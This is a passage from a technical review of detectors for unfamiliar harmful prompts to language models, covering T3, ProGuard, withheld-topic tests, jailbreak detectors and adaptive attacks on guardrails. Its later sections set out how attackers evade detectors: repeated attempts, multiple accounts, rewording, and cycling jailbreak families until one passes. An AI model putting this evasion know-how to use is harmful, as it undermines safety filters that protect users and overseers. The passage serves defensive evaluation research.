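SESG can generate good training samples for a new harm, but only after somebody has found it. Two other approaches try to catch unfamiliar harms earlier, without generating outliers. One models safe requests and flags whatever looks unlike them. The other gives a language model a written list of harm categories and trains it to detect harmful requests that fit none of them.

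### A model of safe text

Ganguly and colleagues object that generated outliers require an "OOD oracle", someone who can anticipate the threat (OOD means out-of-distribution). They train their own system, T3, only on safe text, assuming that ordinary requests fill a fairly compact region of feature space and that harmful prompts fall outside it.

T3 turns each prompt into three vectors with three public text encoders: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 (which SESG also uses for its novelty score) and E5-Large-v2. For each encoder, it compares the prompt with m safe reference prompts. Around every reference prompt it draws a ball just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest neighbours in the reference set. Around the test prompt it draws a ball that holds its k nearest neighbours among the n prompts in the test batch. Four measures follow:

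| Measure | Value for one test prompt | Average if the prompt is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if it lies inside any reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 | Close to 1 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain it, divided by km | 1/m |
| Recall | Number of reference prompts inside its own ball, divided by m | k/n |
| Coverage | 1 if its own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | At most 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ |

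If m is 20,000, n is 10,000 and k is 5, a safe prompt lies inside five reference balls on average, and its own ball contains ten reference prompts. A prompt far from all safe text would lie inside no reference balls.

T3 computes four measures with each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts, then flags any prompt whose numbers are improbable under that model. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. The other uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe data. In the main tests, the safe data were about 40,000 prompts from collections of instructions for AI assistants.

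### What the headline figures measure

The paper reports false alarm rates of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on the Davidson dataset, two collections of offensive and hateful tweets. It compares them with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a small guardrail that it treats as the best baseline. But the same results include stronger rivals. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, scored 51.7% and 10.7%. The table compares T3's support vector version with the best rival on each dataset:

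| Dataset | T3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 25.9% (PolyGuard) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 51.1% (Perspective API) |
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 40.6% (Perspective API) |

T3 still does best on five of the six, usually by a wide margin. Some of the other guardrails have rates of 100%, which are a poor measure of their performance. LlamaGuard, for example, normally outputs a label rather than a graded score, so it has no threshold to adjust. When Ganguly and colleagues used its underlying probabilities instead, its rate on the Davidson dataset fell from 100% to 65.6%.

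These percentages also don't fit the paper's definition of them as false alarm rates. In one test, with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, T3's rate was 4.35%, which is two of the 46 jailbreaks. Ten of the 250 safe prompts would be 4.0%, and 11 would be 4.4%. In another test, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the rate was 22.17%, which is 133 of the harmful prompts and matches no whole number of safe ones.

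The figures are therefore probably unknown acceptance rates, the share of harmful prompts that get through when 95% of safe ones do. This doesn't change the ranking of the systems. At this threshold, T3 misses only 2.0% of the OffensEval tweets but flags 5% of safe prompts, which would be far too many for a filter that blocks requests.

### A harmful prompt on its own

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. In a benchmark, thousands of hateful tweets may arrive together. The five nearest neighbours of each one will mostly be other hateful tweets, so its ball is small and may contain no safe reference prompts. Both measures then fall to zero, and T3 flags the tweet.

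Now suppose a single harmful prompt arrives among 9,999 ordinary requests. Its ball must expand to hold five of those requests. The reference set has twice as many ordinary prompts, so the ball will contain about ten of them on average, the same as for a safe prompt, however far away the harmful prompt is. Recall and coverage can reveal a group of similar harmful prompts, but on average they can't reveal one that arrives alone.

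T3 relies heavily on them. In an ablation, its rates on four benchmarks rose from between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measures to between 20.8% and 34.9% with only precision and density. The higher figures are a better guide to how T3 would handle the first few requests for a new kind of misuse. SESG's clustering rule has a similar weakness, since it needs 30 similar conversations before anyone looks at them.

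A larger encoder evidently doesn't guarantee a better result. With an embedding model of eight billion parameters, T3's rate on OffensEval was 39.8% instead of 2.0%, though it still beat the other outlier detectors in that comparison.

### Must a harmful prompt be unusual?

The argument for T3 is most plausible for jailbreaks, because someone who hides a request in code or a long role-play script has to write something odd. It is much less plausible for new kinds of content, such as the plainly worded request for a fake note or the misinformation that AdaptiveGuard's detector missed in Sangfor's tests.

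The theory behind T3 allows for this. If a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the region that safe prompts occupy, average precision for harmful prompts tends towards 1 − α as the reference set grows. Precision therefore doesn't flag the harmful prompts inside that region. Ganguly and colleagues also prove that average coverage falls when harmful and safe prompts occupy the same region in different proportions, but a difference between two collections doesn't show whether any particular prompt is harmful.

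The paper's own baselines are even more awkward for the assumption. The table gives AUROC on five collections of harmful requests, for the Mahalanobis distance, the better version of T3 and the best guardrail or moderation service:

| Harmful requests | Mahalanobis distance | T3 | Best guardrail or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 27.2% | 96.8% | 89.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 53.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
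| MaliciousInstruct | 22.4% | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| HarmBench | 41.5% | 81.0% | 88.9% |
| BeaverTails | 25.2% | 72.8% | 85.3% |

An AUROC of 25.2% means that the harmful request looked *more* typical than the safe one in about three-quarters of pairs. A plain nearest-neighbour distance did no better on BeaverTails, at 22.1%. By both of these standard measures, many harmful requests are closer to the bulk of the safe data than safe requests are. This may be because the harmful requests are mostly short, plain questions, while safe instructions vary widely in length and subject.

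T3 does much better than either distance, perhaps partly because each collection of harmful requests arrived as a batch. But it did worse than an ordinary guardrail on three of the five collections. On BeaverTails, the collection that Abbas and colleagues used, T3's two versions let through 78% and 88% of the harmful texts.

Ganguly and colleagues reply with a test on HILL, a jailbreak method that rephrases harmful instructions as a learner's innocent questions. T3 reached an AUROC of 98% and missed two of the 46 prompts. This is evidence that a prompt designed to look harmless can still be unusual. But all 46 came from one method, and such prompts tend to share phrasing. The safe prompts came from Dolly, a general set of instructions. A harder test would include real students' questions in the same style among the safe prompts.

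### Detecting the dataset instead of the harm

In most of T3's tests, the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets. A hateful tweet differs from an instruction to an AI assistant in format as well as content, since it may contain hashtags, slang and part of a conversation. A detector could separate the two datasets perfectly without learning anything about hate, and it would then also flag a harmless tweet about football. Traffic classifiers that recognised individual recordings had the same problem.

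The paper doesn't report a control test of T3 on harmless tweets, so it's unclear how much of the 2.0% result comes from style.

The same doubt applies to some of T3's most impressive results. It detected policy violations in computer code and human resources with AUROCs above 99.5%, although it was trained only on general prompts. But the safe prompts in these tests were general too, so the results don't show whether T3 would accept an ordinary question about parental leave. In another test, its support vector version detected toxic text in 14 languages almost equally well, with AUROCs between 97.7% and 98.2%. The safe prompts in that test came from a separate collection of requests to an assistant, so the result doesn't show how T3 would treat a harmless question in Turkish.

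On WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the researchers counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even if the request inside it was benign. This rewards a detector for flagging odd wording whether or not the request is harmful.

One experiment did take both sides from the same source. Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset contains pairs of answers, with a label for the one that people preferred. Ganguly and colleagues treated preferred answers as safe and rejected ones as harmful, and no method did noticeably better than chance. They point out that the test was unusually hard. The two answers in a pair may differ by a single word, and many of the preferred answers contain profanity. So the experiment removed the difference in style, but it also removed much of the difference in harm. (The paper's appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of T3's safe training data, though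 the main text lists only three cleaner collections. If T3 did train on it, some of its "safe" examples were toxic.)

### Harmless requests that look strange

OR-Bench offers a fairer comparison. It contains harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, along with toxic prompts. Because both kinds come from one benchmark, detectors are less likely to tell them apart by style. The two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 91.1% and 93.4%, and they missed 22.2% and 25.2% of toxic prompts at the usual threshold, compared with 14.8% for a small LlamaGuard, 43.5% for DuoGuard and 53.2% for PolyGuard.

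This is a respectable result, but for this test alone, T3's training data were 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept a kind of borderline request once it has thousands of examples, but not how it would handle the first such request. A detector that models safety has its own version of the oracle problem, because someone must collect examples of every legitimate use, and people keep inventing new ones.

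There is some evidence that unusual requests needn't set off an anomaly detector. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector for models that accept both text and pictures. It works in three steps:

1. A simple classifier at each layer of the model learns to separate safe inputs from plainly harmful ones. Its output is the probability that the input is harmful. The training set has only 100 pairs and no jailbreaks.
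2. The probabilities from the most accurate layers form a vector S, which has a few dozen numbers at most.
3. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input, trains on the vectors of safe inputs only. The anomaly score is its reconstruction error, δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖², where Ŝ is the reconstruction.

The researchers then tried harmless exam questions from subjects far from the training data. The table gives average anomaly scores on three models:

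| Model | Ordinary safe inputs | Art | Computer science | Mathematics | Six kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 to 0.83 |
| CogVLM | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 to 0.54 |

The exam questions scored about the same as ordinary inputs and well below the attacks, probably because of the detector's first step. The vector S records how harmful an input looks at each layer and discards most information about its subject, so an unusual subject has little effect on S. T3's encoders keep that information. The drawback of Liang and colleagues' detector is that it has to learn from some harmful examples, and a new harm that looks safe at every layer would presumably pass.

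Averages also don't show the difficult cases. A harmless request for Python code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an attack that hid its text in a mirrored image. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1% of safe inputs, the detector caught no attacks of this kind on any of the three models, even though its AUROC on them was between 88.0% and 96.5%. The safe and attack inputs again came from different datasets, so even these figures may overstate the detector's performance.

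In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more overlap when they plotted a Llama model's internal representations of seven jailbreak families. The families lay in different places, but some overlapped with harmless prompts, including ones that mention sensitive subjects. A plot like this can mislead because it reduces thousands of dimensions to three, so groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in a dimension it leaves out. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the plots alone can't establish how the original space is arranged.

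A more informative result in the same paper comes from an ablation of TERM, a defence that acts while the model writes its answer. TERM monitors attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier words, and dampens part of the model's computation when the entropy stays high. It decides what counts as high by comparing the entropy with its level while the model was reading that prompt. Without this individual baseline, the share of jailbreaks stopped fell only from 97.0% to 93.7%, but the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 1.4% to 77.8%. Harmless prompts evidently vary so much that a single baseline for all of them can be useless, at least for this signal.

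Dang and colleagues also report nearly perfect separation between harmful and benign prompts at some layers, with AUROCs close to 100%. But the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the benign ones were school mathematics problems, so we should expect a network to tell them apart.

### A guardrail that can reject its own list

A distance score can flag a request as unusual without showing what is wrong with it. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail to name the problem. The seven-billion-parameter model takes text and pictures as input, and its instructions include a list of harm categories. It classifies the content as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, picks a category from the list or proposes a name for a missing one.

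The full list has 11 categories, such as financial crime, divided into 28 subcategories. The training set has about 87,000 examples, split almost evenly among text, pictures and combinations of the two. To teach the model that a list can be incomplete, the researchers randomly delete categories from the copy it sees. The model should choose the right category if it is still there, and otherwise recognise that nothing fits and propose a name. The researchers also shuffle the category numbers so that the model can't memorise them.

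ProGuard is trained with reinforcement learning. It produces several answers to each example, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer gets 1 point for each correct judgement of whether the request or the response is safe. For harmful content, it can also get 0.5 points for correctly judging whether the category is on the list, and up to 0.5 more for choosing the right category or proposing a good name.

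To score a proposed name, the researchers compare it with a bank of synonyms for the deleted category. A text encoder measures the similarity to each one. If s_max is the highest similarity and s_mean the average, the reward for the name is

r = max{ (s_max − 0.7)/0.6, (s_mean − 0.6)/0.8, 0 }

(The paper prints the highest similarity in both fractions, which would make the first one redundant.) Suppose the deleted category is financial fraud and the model proposes "money scams", with a highest similarity of 0.85 and an average of 0.72. The fractions are 0.25 and 0.15, so the name earns 0.25 and the category reward is 0.75, in addition to any reward for judging safety. A perfect match would earn 0.5 for the name. Using the average gives some credit to a guess in roughly the right area. When human experts compared two proposed names, they agreed with the reward's ranking more than 80% of the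 time.

### Half the list removed

For the main test, Yu and colleagues deleted half of the categories from each of several lists, including lists from other organisations that use different names. The table shows how well two models recognised that a harm was missing from the list, measured by F1. It also shows ProGuard's average naming reward, rescaled so that a perfect name scores 100:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, F1 | ProGuard, F1 | ProGuard, naming |
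|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0, text | 35.7 | 63.6 | 20.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation, text | 33.9 | 67.9 | 29.1 |
| ProGuard's own list, text | 31.7 | 56.9 | 32.6 |
| BeaverTails-V, text and pictures | 51.1 | 63.1 | 16.0 |
| ProGuard's own list, text and pictures | 43.0 | 60.3 | 26.9 |
| LlavaGuard, pictures | 57.1 | 66.9 | 6.0 |
| ProGuard's own list, pictures | 48.4 | 57.6 | 18.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a 52.6% relative improvement in detecting unlisted risks, but the absolute scores are less impressive. Average F1 is 43.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 62.3 for ProGuard.

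If half of the harmful examples belonged to deleted categories and "none of these" counts as the positive answer, a guardrail that always gave that answer would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7. ProGuard exceeds that on only two of the seven tests. The real proportions may differ, since some categories have more examples than others, but the comparison suggests that F1 alone can't show how good ProGuard's judgement is. Yu and colleagues observe that the commercial models tend to force harmful content into an existing category, so ProGuard may score higher partly because it answers "none of these" more often. Separate figures for precision and recall would show whether it does.

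ProGuard's names for new harms are even weaker. Their average scores range from 6.0 to 32.6, on a scale where the invented answer "money scams" would score 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed better names on two of the lists without special training for the task. A reviewer might still find a poor name more useful than a distance score alone.

The larger limitation is that the researchers removed categories from the list the model reads, but not from its training data. Examples of financial fraud appeared throughout ProGuard's training, and when that category was missing from the list, the model was rewarded for supplying the name. The test on ProGuard's own list therefore measures whether the model can detect that a familiar harm is missing. The other organisations' lists have unfamiliar names, but their harms overlap heavily with ProGuard's, and some of the training data came from the same collections.

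The test also starts from content already known to be harmful, so it doesn't show how often ProGuard would pass an unfamiliar harm as safe. A proper test would remove a harm from both the list and the training data, mix examples of it with harmless requests on the same subject, and count how many of the harmful examples ProGuard labels safe.

### Leaving out whole topics

Researchers can run a simpler version of that test on any guardrail by withholding one kind of harm from training. The guardrail in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* performed well on three of four withheld topics, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, was 62.2%.

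Its design may explain this. The guardrail has at most 304 million parameters and makes two predictions, one about the whole prompt and one about which words make it unsafe. The researchers masked the highlighted words to check that they influence the decision. When the medium-sized version was trained and tested on prompts from the Aegis2.0 collection, masking the most suspicious word in each prompt lowered its F1 from 86.5 to 66.7, and masking three lowered it to 40.4.

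A guardrail that depends so heavily on a few words should recognise a new topic if it shares alarming vocabulary with the old ones, as many violent and criminal requests do. But a request to reproduce a whole chapter of a novel contains no alarming words, and whether it is harmful depends on who owns the text. This explanation is a guess, since the masking test didn't look at copyright separately, but it would also explain why false territorial claims were so hard for the guardrails that Sangfor tested.

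Performance can drop even on familiar harms when the test data come from a different collection than the training data. The largest version, trained on Aegis2.0, had an F1 of 87.5 on that collection, 79.0 on WildGuardMix and 70.0 on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. A drop on a withheld topic is therefore easier to interpret if its examples come from the same collection as the training data, because a change of source could otherwise account for much of the drop.

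In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They left one jailbreak strategy out of training at a time, then tested the model on that strategy. It missed none of the prompts that claim a special operating mode or tell the chatbot to act as a superior model. It missed 4% each of role-play prompts and prompts that ask the chatbot to simulate being jailbroken. Its highest miss rate was 8%, for prompts that give a moral argument for breaking the rules. When every strategy appeared in training, it missed 1.7% of jailbreaks.

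Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinctive a strategy is, the more likely the detector is to miss it. Three of the five strategies belong to one broader group, so when one of them was missing from the training data, closely related strategies were still there. Moral appeals had no closely related strategies. This matches the copyright result, but five strategies are few, and the evidence on moral appeals is limited. People had labelled only ten of them. A classifier assigned the remaining labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some moral appeals may have been in the training data under another label.

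Missing 8% is still far better than the copyright result, and the difference between novelty of form and novelty of content probably explains much of the gap. Almost any jailbreak has to deal with the chatbot's rules somehow, whereas a plainly worded request for a new kind of harm doesn't need to mention them. Hawkins and colleagues found that words such as "OpenAI", "guidelines" and "ethical" were common in jailbreak prompts, and a moral appeal is likely to use them too.

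## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most tests so far used unseen attacks. Researchers left a harm category or a family of jailbreaks out of training, then tested the detector on existing examples from it, unchanged. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker chooses an input because the detector accepts it.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a harmful request and a guardrail accepts 50 of them. A test that picks phrasings at random will show an acceptance rate of about 5%. An attacker who finds one of the 50 can use it every time, even though the guardrail's average score hasn't changed.

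AUROC has the same limitation because it averages over pairs of inputs. A detector could have an AUROC of 99% and still rank one unknown in 100 as more ordinary than every known input. This matters little if unknowns arrive at random, but it is a serious weakness if an attacker can find those inputs.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker doesn't need to understand the detector to benefit from this. If each attempt has a probability p of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

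P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of a success if 5% pass | Chance of a success if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Reducing the acceptance rate from 5% to 1% therefore makes the attacker try about five times as often.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Most detectors give the same answer to the same text, and close variants of a request tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, 5% of harmful requests always pass and the rest never do, so 60 attempts at one request have only a 5% chance of success. But an attacker may learn from each failure. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after every rejection, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts passes is 82%, compared with 51% if it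 stays at 5%.

Account bans limit the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a service closes an account after three flagged requests, and 5% of attempts pass, each account gives the attacker a 14% chance of getting a request through. With 20 accounts, the attacker gets at least 60 attempts and a 95% chance. The value of a ban depends largely on how hard it is to open another account.

Bans also affect harmless users. With a false alarm rate of 1% per request, about 8% of people who send 100 acceptable requests would get at least three flags. At 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer jailbreak filter refuses, about one person in 50,000 would. These figures also assume that flags are independent, but a pupil researching gambling addiction for a school project might set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

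Rate limits slow attackers down, though they don't change the odds of any one attempt. At ten attempts a day, 60 attempts take six days, and Sangfor's system can learn a new threat within a day of someone finding it. But someone has to notice the failed attempts before the system can learn from them.

A guardrail can also take earlier messages into account. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes one that accumulates risk over a conversation. In a test of the most that the text could reveal, GPT-4o-mini read entire transcripts and separated risky conversations from harmless ones perfectly. The paper describes that approach as too slow, costly and intrusive for deployment. A guardrail that adds up risk within one conversation would presumably start from zero when the attacker opened a new one.

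None of these measures stops an attacker from experimenting elsewhere. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports an attack on an image classifier protected by a Mahalanobis detector. The detector flagged every altered picture when the attack ignored it, but none when the attack took it into account. At least 99% of the altered pictures still had the effect the attacker wanted. They also evaded a second detector that the researchers fitted to separate data, so the attacker needed to know what kind of detector was in use but not its exact settings.

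AdaptiveGuard uses the same kind of distance on text. Yang and colleagues measured its 95.5% recall on a fixed set of prompts, so that figure doesn't show how well it would detect prompts written to evade it.

### AROS and small changes to images

Image researchers usually test adaptive attacks by limiting how much the attacker may change each picture. If x is the original picture and x* the altered one, a norm-bounded perturbation satisfies

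‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm here is the largest change to any single colour value. A common limit is ε = 8/255, so no value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The picture still looks almost the same to a person, so the correct answer doesn't change. The attacker looks for the change within that limit that misleads the detector most.

Such changes do far more damage than random ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, VOS had an AUROC of 87.9% on unaltered pictures, 56.2% with random noise added and 4.2% under attack. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, report these figures and propose a more resistant detector called AROS. It works in four steps:

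1. AROS trains a classifier on perturbed pictures of the known classes, then keeps the part that produces feature vectors.
2. It draws boundary outliers in feature space, much as VOS does. Mirzaei and Mathis call them "fake" embeddings.
3. It feeds the real and fake vectors into a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that moves a vector gradually along a path.
4. A final layer takes the end of the path and outputs the probability that the input is an outlier.

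The third step follows the equation

dz/dt = h(z)

where z starts as the feature vector and the network h determines how fast and in which direction it moves. A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because a vector placed there stays put. The stability constraint encourages the network to form equilibria that attract nearby vectors, as the bottom of a bowl attracts a marble. If an attacker pushes the marble a little way up the side, it rolls back.

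Suppose a single feature z changes according to dz/dt = −2(z − 3). Its equilibrium is 3, and any deviation from it shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). AROS follows the path until t = 5, by which time an initial deviation of 0.1 would have shrunk to less than 0.00001.

With many features, a disturbance in one can push the others. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of h, with entries aᵢⱼ. Small deviations die out if every row satisfies

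aᵢᵢ < 0 and |aᵢᵢ| > sum over j ≠ i of |aᵢⱼ|

In other words, each feature pulls itself back more strongly than all the others together can push it away. AROS adds two penalties to its training loss to encourage this:

0.05 × exp(Σᵢ aᵢᵢ) + 0.05 × exp(Σᵢ [Σⱼ≠ᵢ |aᵢⱼ| − |aᵢᵢ|])

(The paper has a minus sign in the first exponent, but this must be a slip because it would encourage instability.) Another term keeps the starting vectors close to equilibria.

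After an attacker changes an input, its feature vector returns to its original equilibrium only if the change doesn't push it into the region around another equilibrium. AROS therefore uses a final layer designed to keep the equilibria for known inputs and outliers far apart. But the theorems behind the method apply near an equilibrium and don't guarantee that every permitted change to a picture leaves its feature vector in the right region, so the evidence for AROS's robustness comes from testing.

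### How well AROS resisted attack

Mirzaei and Mathis altered both known and unknown pictures, making the known ones look strange and the unknown ones look familiar. A completely successful attack reverses the ranking, so AUROC can fall to 0% instead of stopping at 50%. The best of the eight rival methods under attack was RODEO, which Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) describe in *RODEO*. The table gives AUROC:

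| Detector | CIFAR-10 known, unaltered | CIFAR-10 known, attacked | CIFAR-100 known, unaltered | CIFAR-100 known, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 87.9% | 4.2% | 71.3% | 5.4% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 61.5% | 29.0% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 74.3% | 67.0% |

Each collection supplied the unknowns for the other. AROS raised AUROC under attack from 37.8% to 80.1% in one test and from 29.0% to 67.0% in the other. The strongest attack Mirzaei and Mathis tried lowered AROS's scores only a little further, to 76.4% and 65.2%.

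AROS's advantage over RODEO was smaller when the known and unknown classes came from the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 split this way, AROS scored 69.5% under attack and RODEO scored 62.7%. Averaged over six datasets, AROS scored 69.3% and RODEO scored 52.1%.

An attacker has a good chance of evading even AROS. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, its FPR95 was 39.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.2% under attack. The paper doesn't specify which inputs count as positive. If 45.2% is the rate at which AROS accepts unknown inputs, an attacker making four independent attempts would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

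To see what each part of AROS contributes, Mirzaei and Mathis replaced them one at a time. The figures are AUROC under attack:

| Version | CIFAR-10 known | CIFAR-100 known |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 80.1% | 67.0% |
| Random noise instead of boundary outliers | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary final layer | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| First classifier trained without perturbed pictures | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| No stability terms in the loss | 17.6% | 12.7% |

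Placing the outliers near the known classes added 3.6 and 5.7 points. In four other pairings of known and unknown sets, it added between 1.8 and 8.3 points. The stability terms added 62.5 and 54.3 points in the two tests shown. The noise vectors are also generated outliers, so this experiment measures the effect of where outliers are placed but doesn't test whether the detector needs them. The result resembles the one for VOS, where pure noise in feature space gave nearly half of the improvement.

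Another comparison suggests that much of AROS's robustness doesn't depend on generated outliers. Mirzaei and Mathis combined OpenMax with SODEF, an older classifier that has a similar stability constraint. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the combination reached 65.3% under attack, about two-thirds of the way from RODEO's score to AROS's.

### RODEO's rejection class

RODEO is more relevant here because it trains a rejection class on boundary outliers. It starts with the name of a known class, such as "screw", and finds a related word, such as "nail", or adds a defect, as in "broken screw". It takes a real picture of a screw, adds noise, and has an image generator remove the noise while steering the picture towards the new description. A filter discards results that still look too much like the known class.

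The classifier then trains on perturbed versions of both the real and the generated pictures:

minimise over the network: average of [max over permitted x* of loss(x*, y)]

The inner maximum finds the most damaging permitted change to each picture, and training adjusts the network to give the right answer despite that change. For a generated picture, the right answer y is class K+1.

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that outliers close to the known classes matter more under attack. In a simplified version of their argument, known inputs are centred at 0 on a line and unknown inputs at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers are centred at 4, the best boundary is at 2. An attacker who can move each unknown input by 0.5 towards the known inputs then gets 6.7% of them accepted, compared with 2.3% without an attack. If the training outliers are centred at 6, the boundary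 shifts to 3, and the acceptance rate is 30.9% with the attack and 15.9% without it.

The experiments support this. The table gives average AUROC over six image collections, with one class at a time as the known class:

| Training outliers | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 54.8% | 7.1% |
| GAN pictures from sparse regions | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 76.6% | 36.5% |
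| RODEO's generated pictures | 85.1% | 65.6% |

The results behind this average again depend on how closely the outliers resemble the known data. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, ordinary ImageNet photographs did almost as well under attack as RODEO's pictures, scoring 69.3% against 70.2%. With head scans as the known data, the photographs scored 1.3% and RODEO's pictures scored 68.6%. Everyday photographs resemble CIFAR-10 images but not head scans.

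Nearby outliers mattered a great deal in RODEO but only slightly in AROS. One likely reason is that RODEO's outliers shape the whole network, which learns little from noise pictures because they are so easy to recognise. AROS adds its outliers after training a robust set of features, and its stability terms contribute much of the remaining robustness.

Across a larger set of 11 collections, RODEO's average AUROC was 83.7% on unaltered pictures and 63.5% under attack. These figures aren't directly comparable with AROS's main results, because the task was different and the attacker could make only smaller changes to the high-resolution pictures. RODEO's scores under attack also varied widely between collections, with 94.6% on handwritten digits and 14.9% on flaws in manufactured goods.

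*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its results over one condition without an attack and five with different attacks. This is more thorough than testing a single attack, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the worst result would be more informative than the average.

### Why a rewording is not a small perturbation

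The limit on changes to an image keeps the picture's meaning fixed and defines a region that the defender can search during training. No similar limit works for text, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and translating a sentence changes every word but preserves its meaning.

What the attacker needs is an input that achieves the same aim and gets past the detector. For a request x, let S(x) be the set of all texts that would serve the same harmful purpose. If the detector flags inputs with a score above τ, it is robust for that request only if

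min over x′ in S(x) of score(x′) > τ

For an image, the pictures within ε of the original are a small, well-defined part of S(x). For text, nobody can list S(x) or define its boundary. People can reword many harmful requests so that a detector classifies them as ordinary, and a guarantee for small changes would not cover most of those rewordings.

Disguising traffic falls somewhere in between, since padding can greatly change how a flow looks but uses bandwidth. Rewording may require only the attacker's time.

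AROS's constraint acts on feature vectors, so developers could apply it to a text model. Adapting it would be easier if rewordings of a request stayed close together in feature space and far from acceptable requests. Suppose a harmful request and an acceptable one on the same topic are 1.0 apart, and rewordings of each can lie up to 0.7 from the original. The two regions then overlap, and a detector that pulled every vector back to its original would need to send the same point in the overlap to both originals. Researchers could measure these distances before trying to adapt AROS.

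Training on altered examples carries over more easily from images to text, with rewordings instead of changed pixels. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tests this on a detector for malicious instructions in text that AI agents read. The detector's performance clearly fell under adaptive attacks. Training it on paraphrases written by a language model made it more robust, even to attacks much stronger than the paraphrases. On one benchmark, it could keep the attack success rate below 10% while barely affecting the agents' ordinary work, though results varied considerably between groups of tasks.

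That is encouraging for known harms, because developers have examples to paraphrase. For an unknown harm, they would have to paraphrase generated outliers, and the paraphrases would miss any kind of misuse that the outliers didn't cover.

### Jailbreak detectors at fixed false-alarm budgets

Some jailbreak detectors do badly at realistic thresholds even when attackers don't adapt to them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that examine a chatbot's internal signals and a simpler one that measures how surprising the text is. It used 12 published families of jailbreaks and excluded attackers who adapt to the detector.

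Setting a threshold was itself difficult. When they chose one that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts, using a curated collection of instructions, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users. They then set the thresholds on real-user prompts instead. The table shows the results on Llama 3:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Caught at a 1% budget | Caught at a 5% budget | Most difficult family for MTK, 5% budget |
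|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.2% | 17.4% | 74.2% | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 94.7% | 20.0% | 64.6% | 0.8% |
| Linear probe | 93.8% | 41.6% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 59.1% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Text surprise | 59.5% | 16.0% | 23.3% | 100.0% |

Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the detectors. Across all four chatbots in the study, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average at the 1% budget.

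The last column is more relevant to an adaptive attacker. MTK caught 74.2% of jailbreaks on average at the 5% budget, but an attacker who tried the published families one after another would soon reach one that MTK almost never caught. This is the simplest kind of adaptation and requires no knowledge of MTK. The text-surprise detector caught every jailbreak in that family, so combining detectors could catch the ones MTK misses, although each additional detector can add false alarms.

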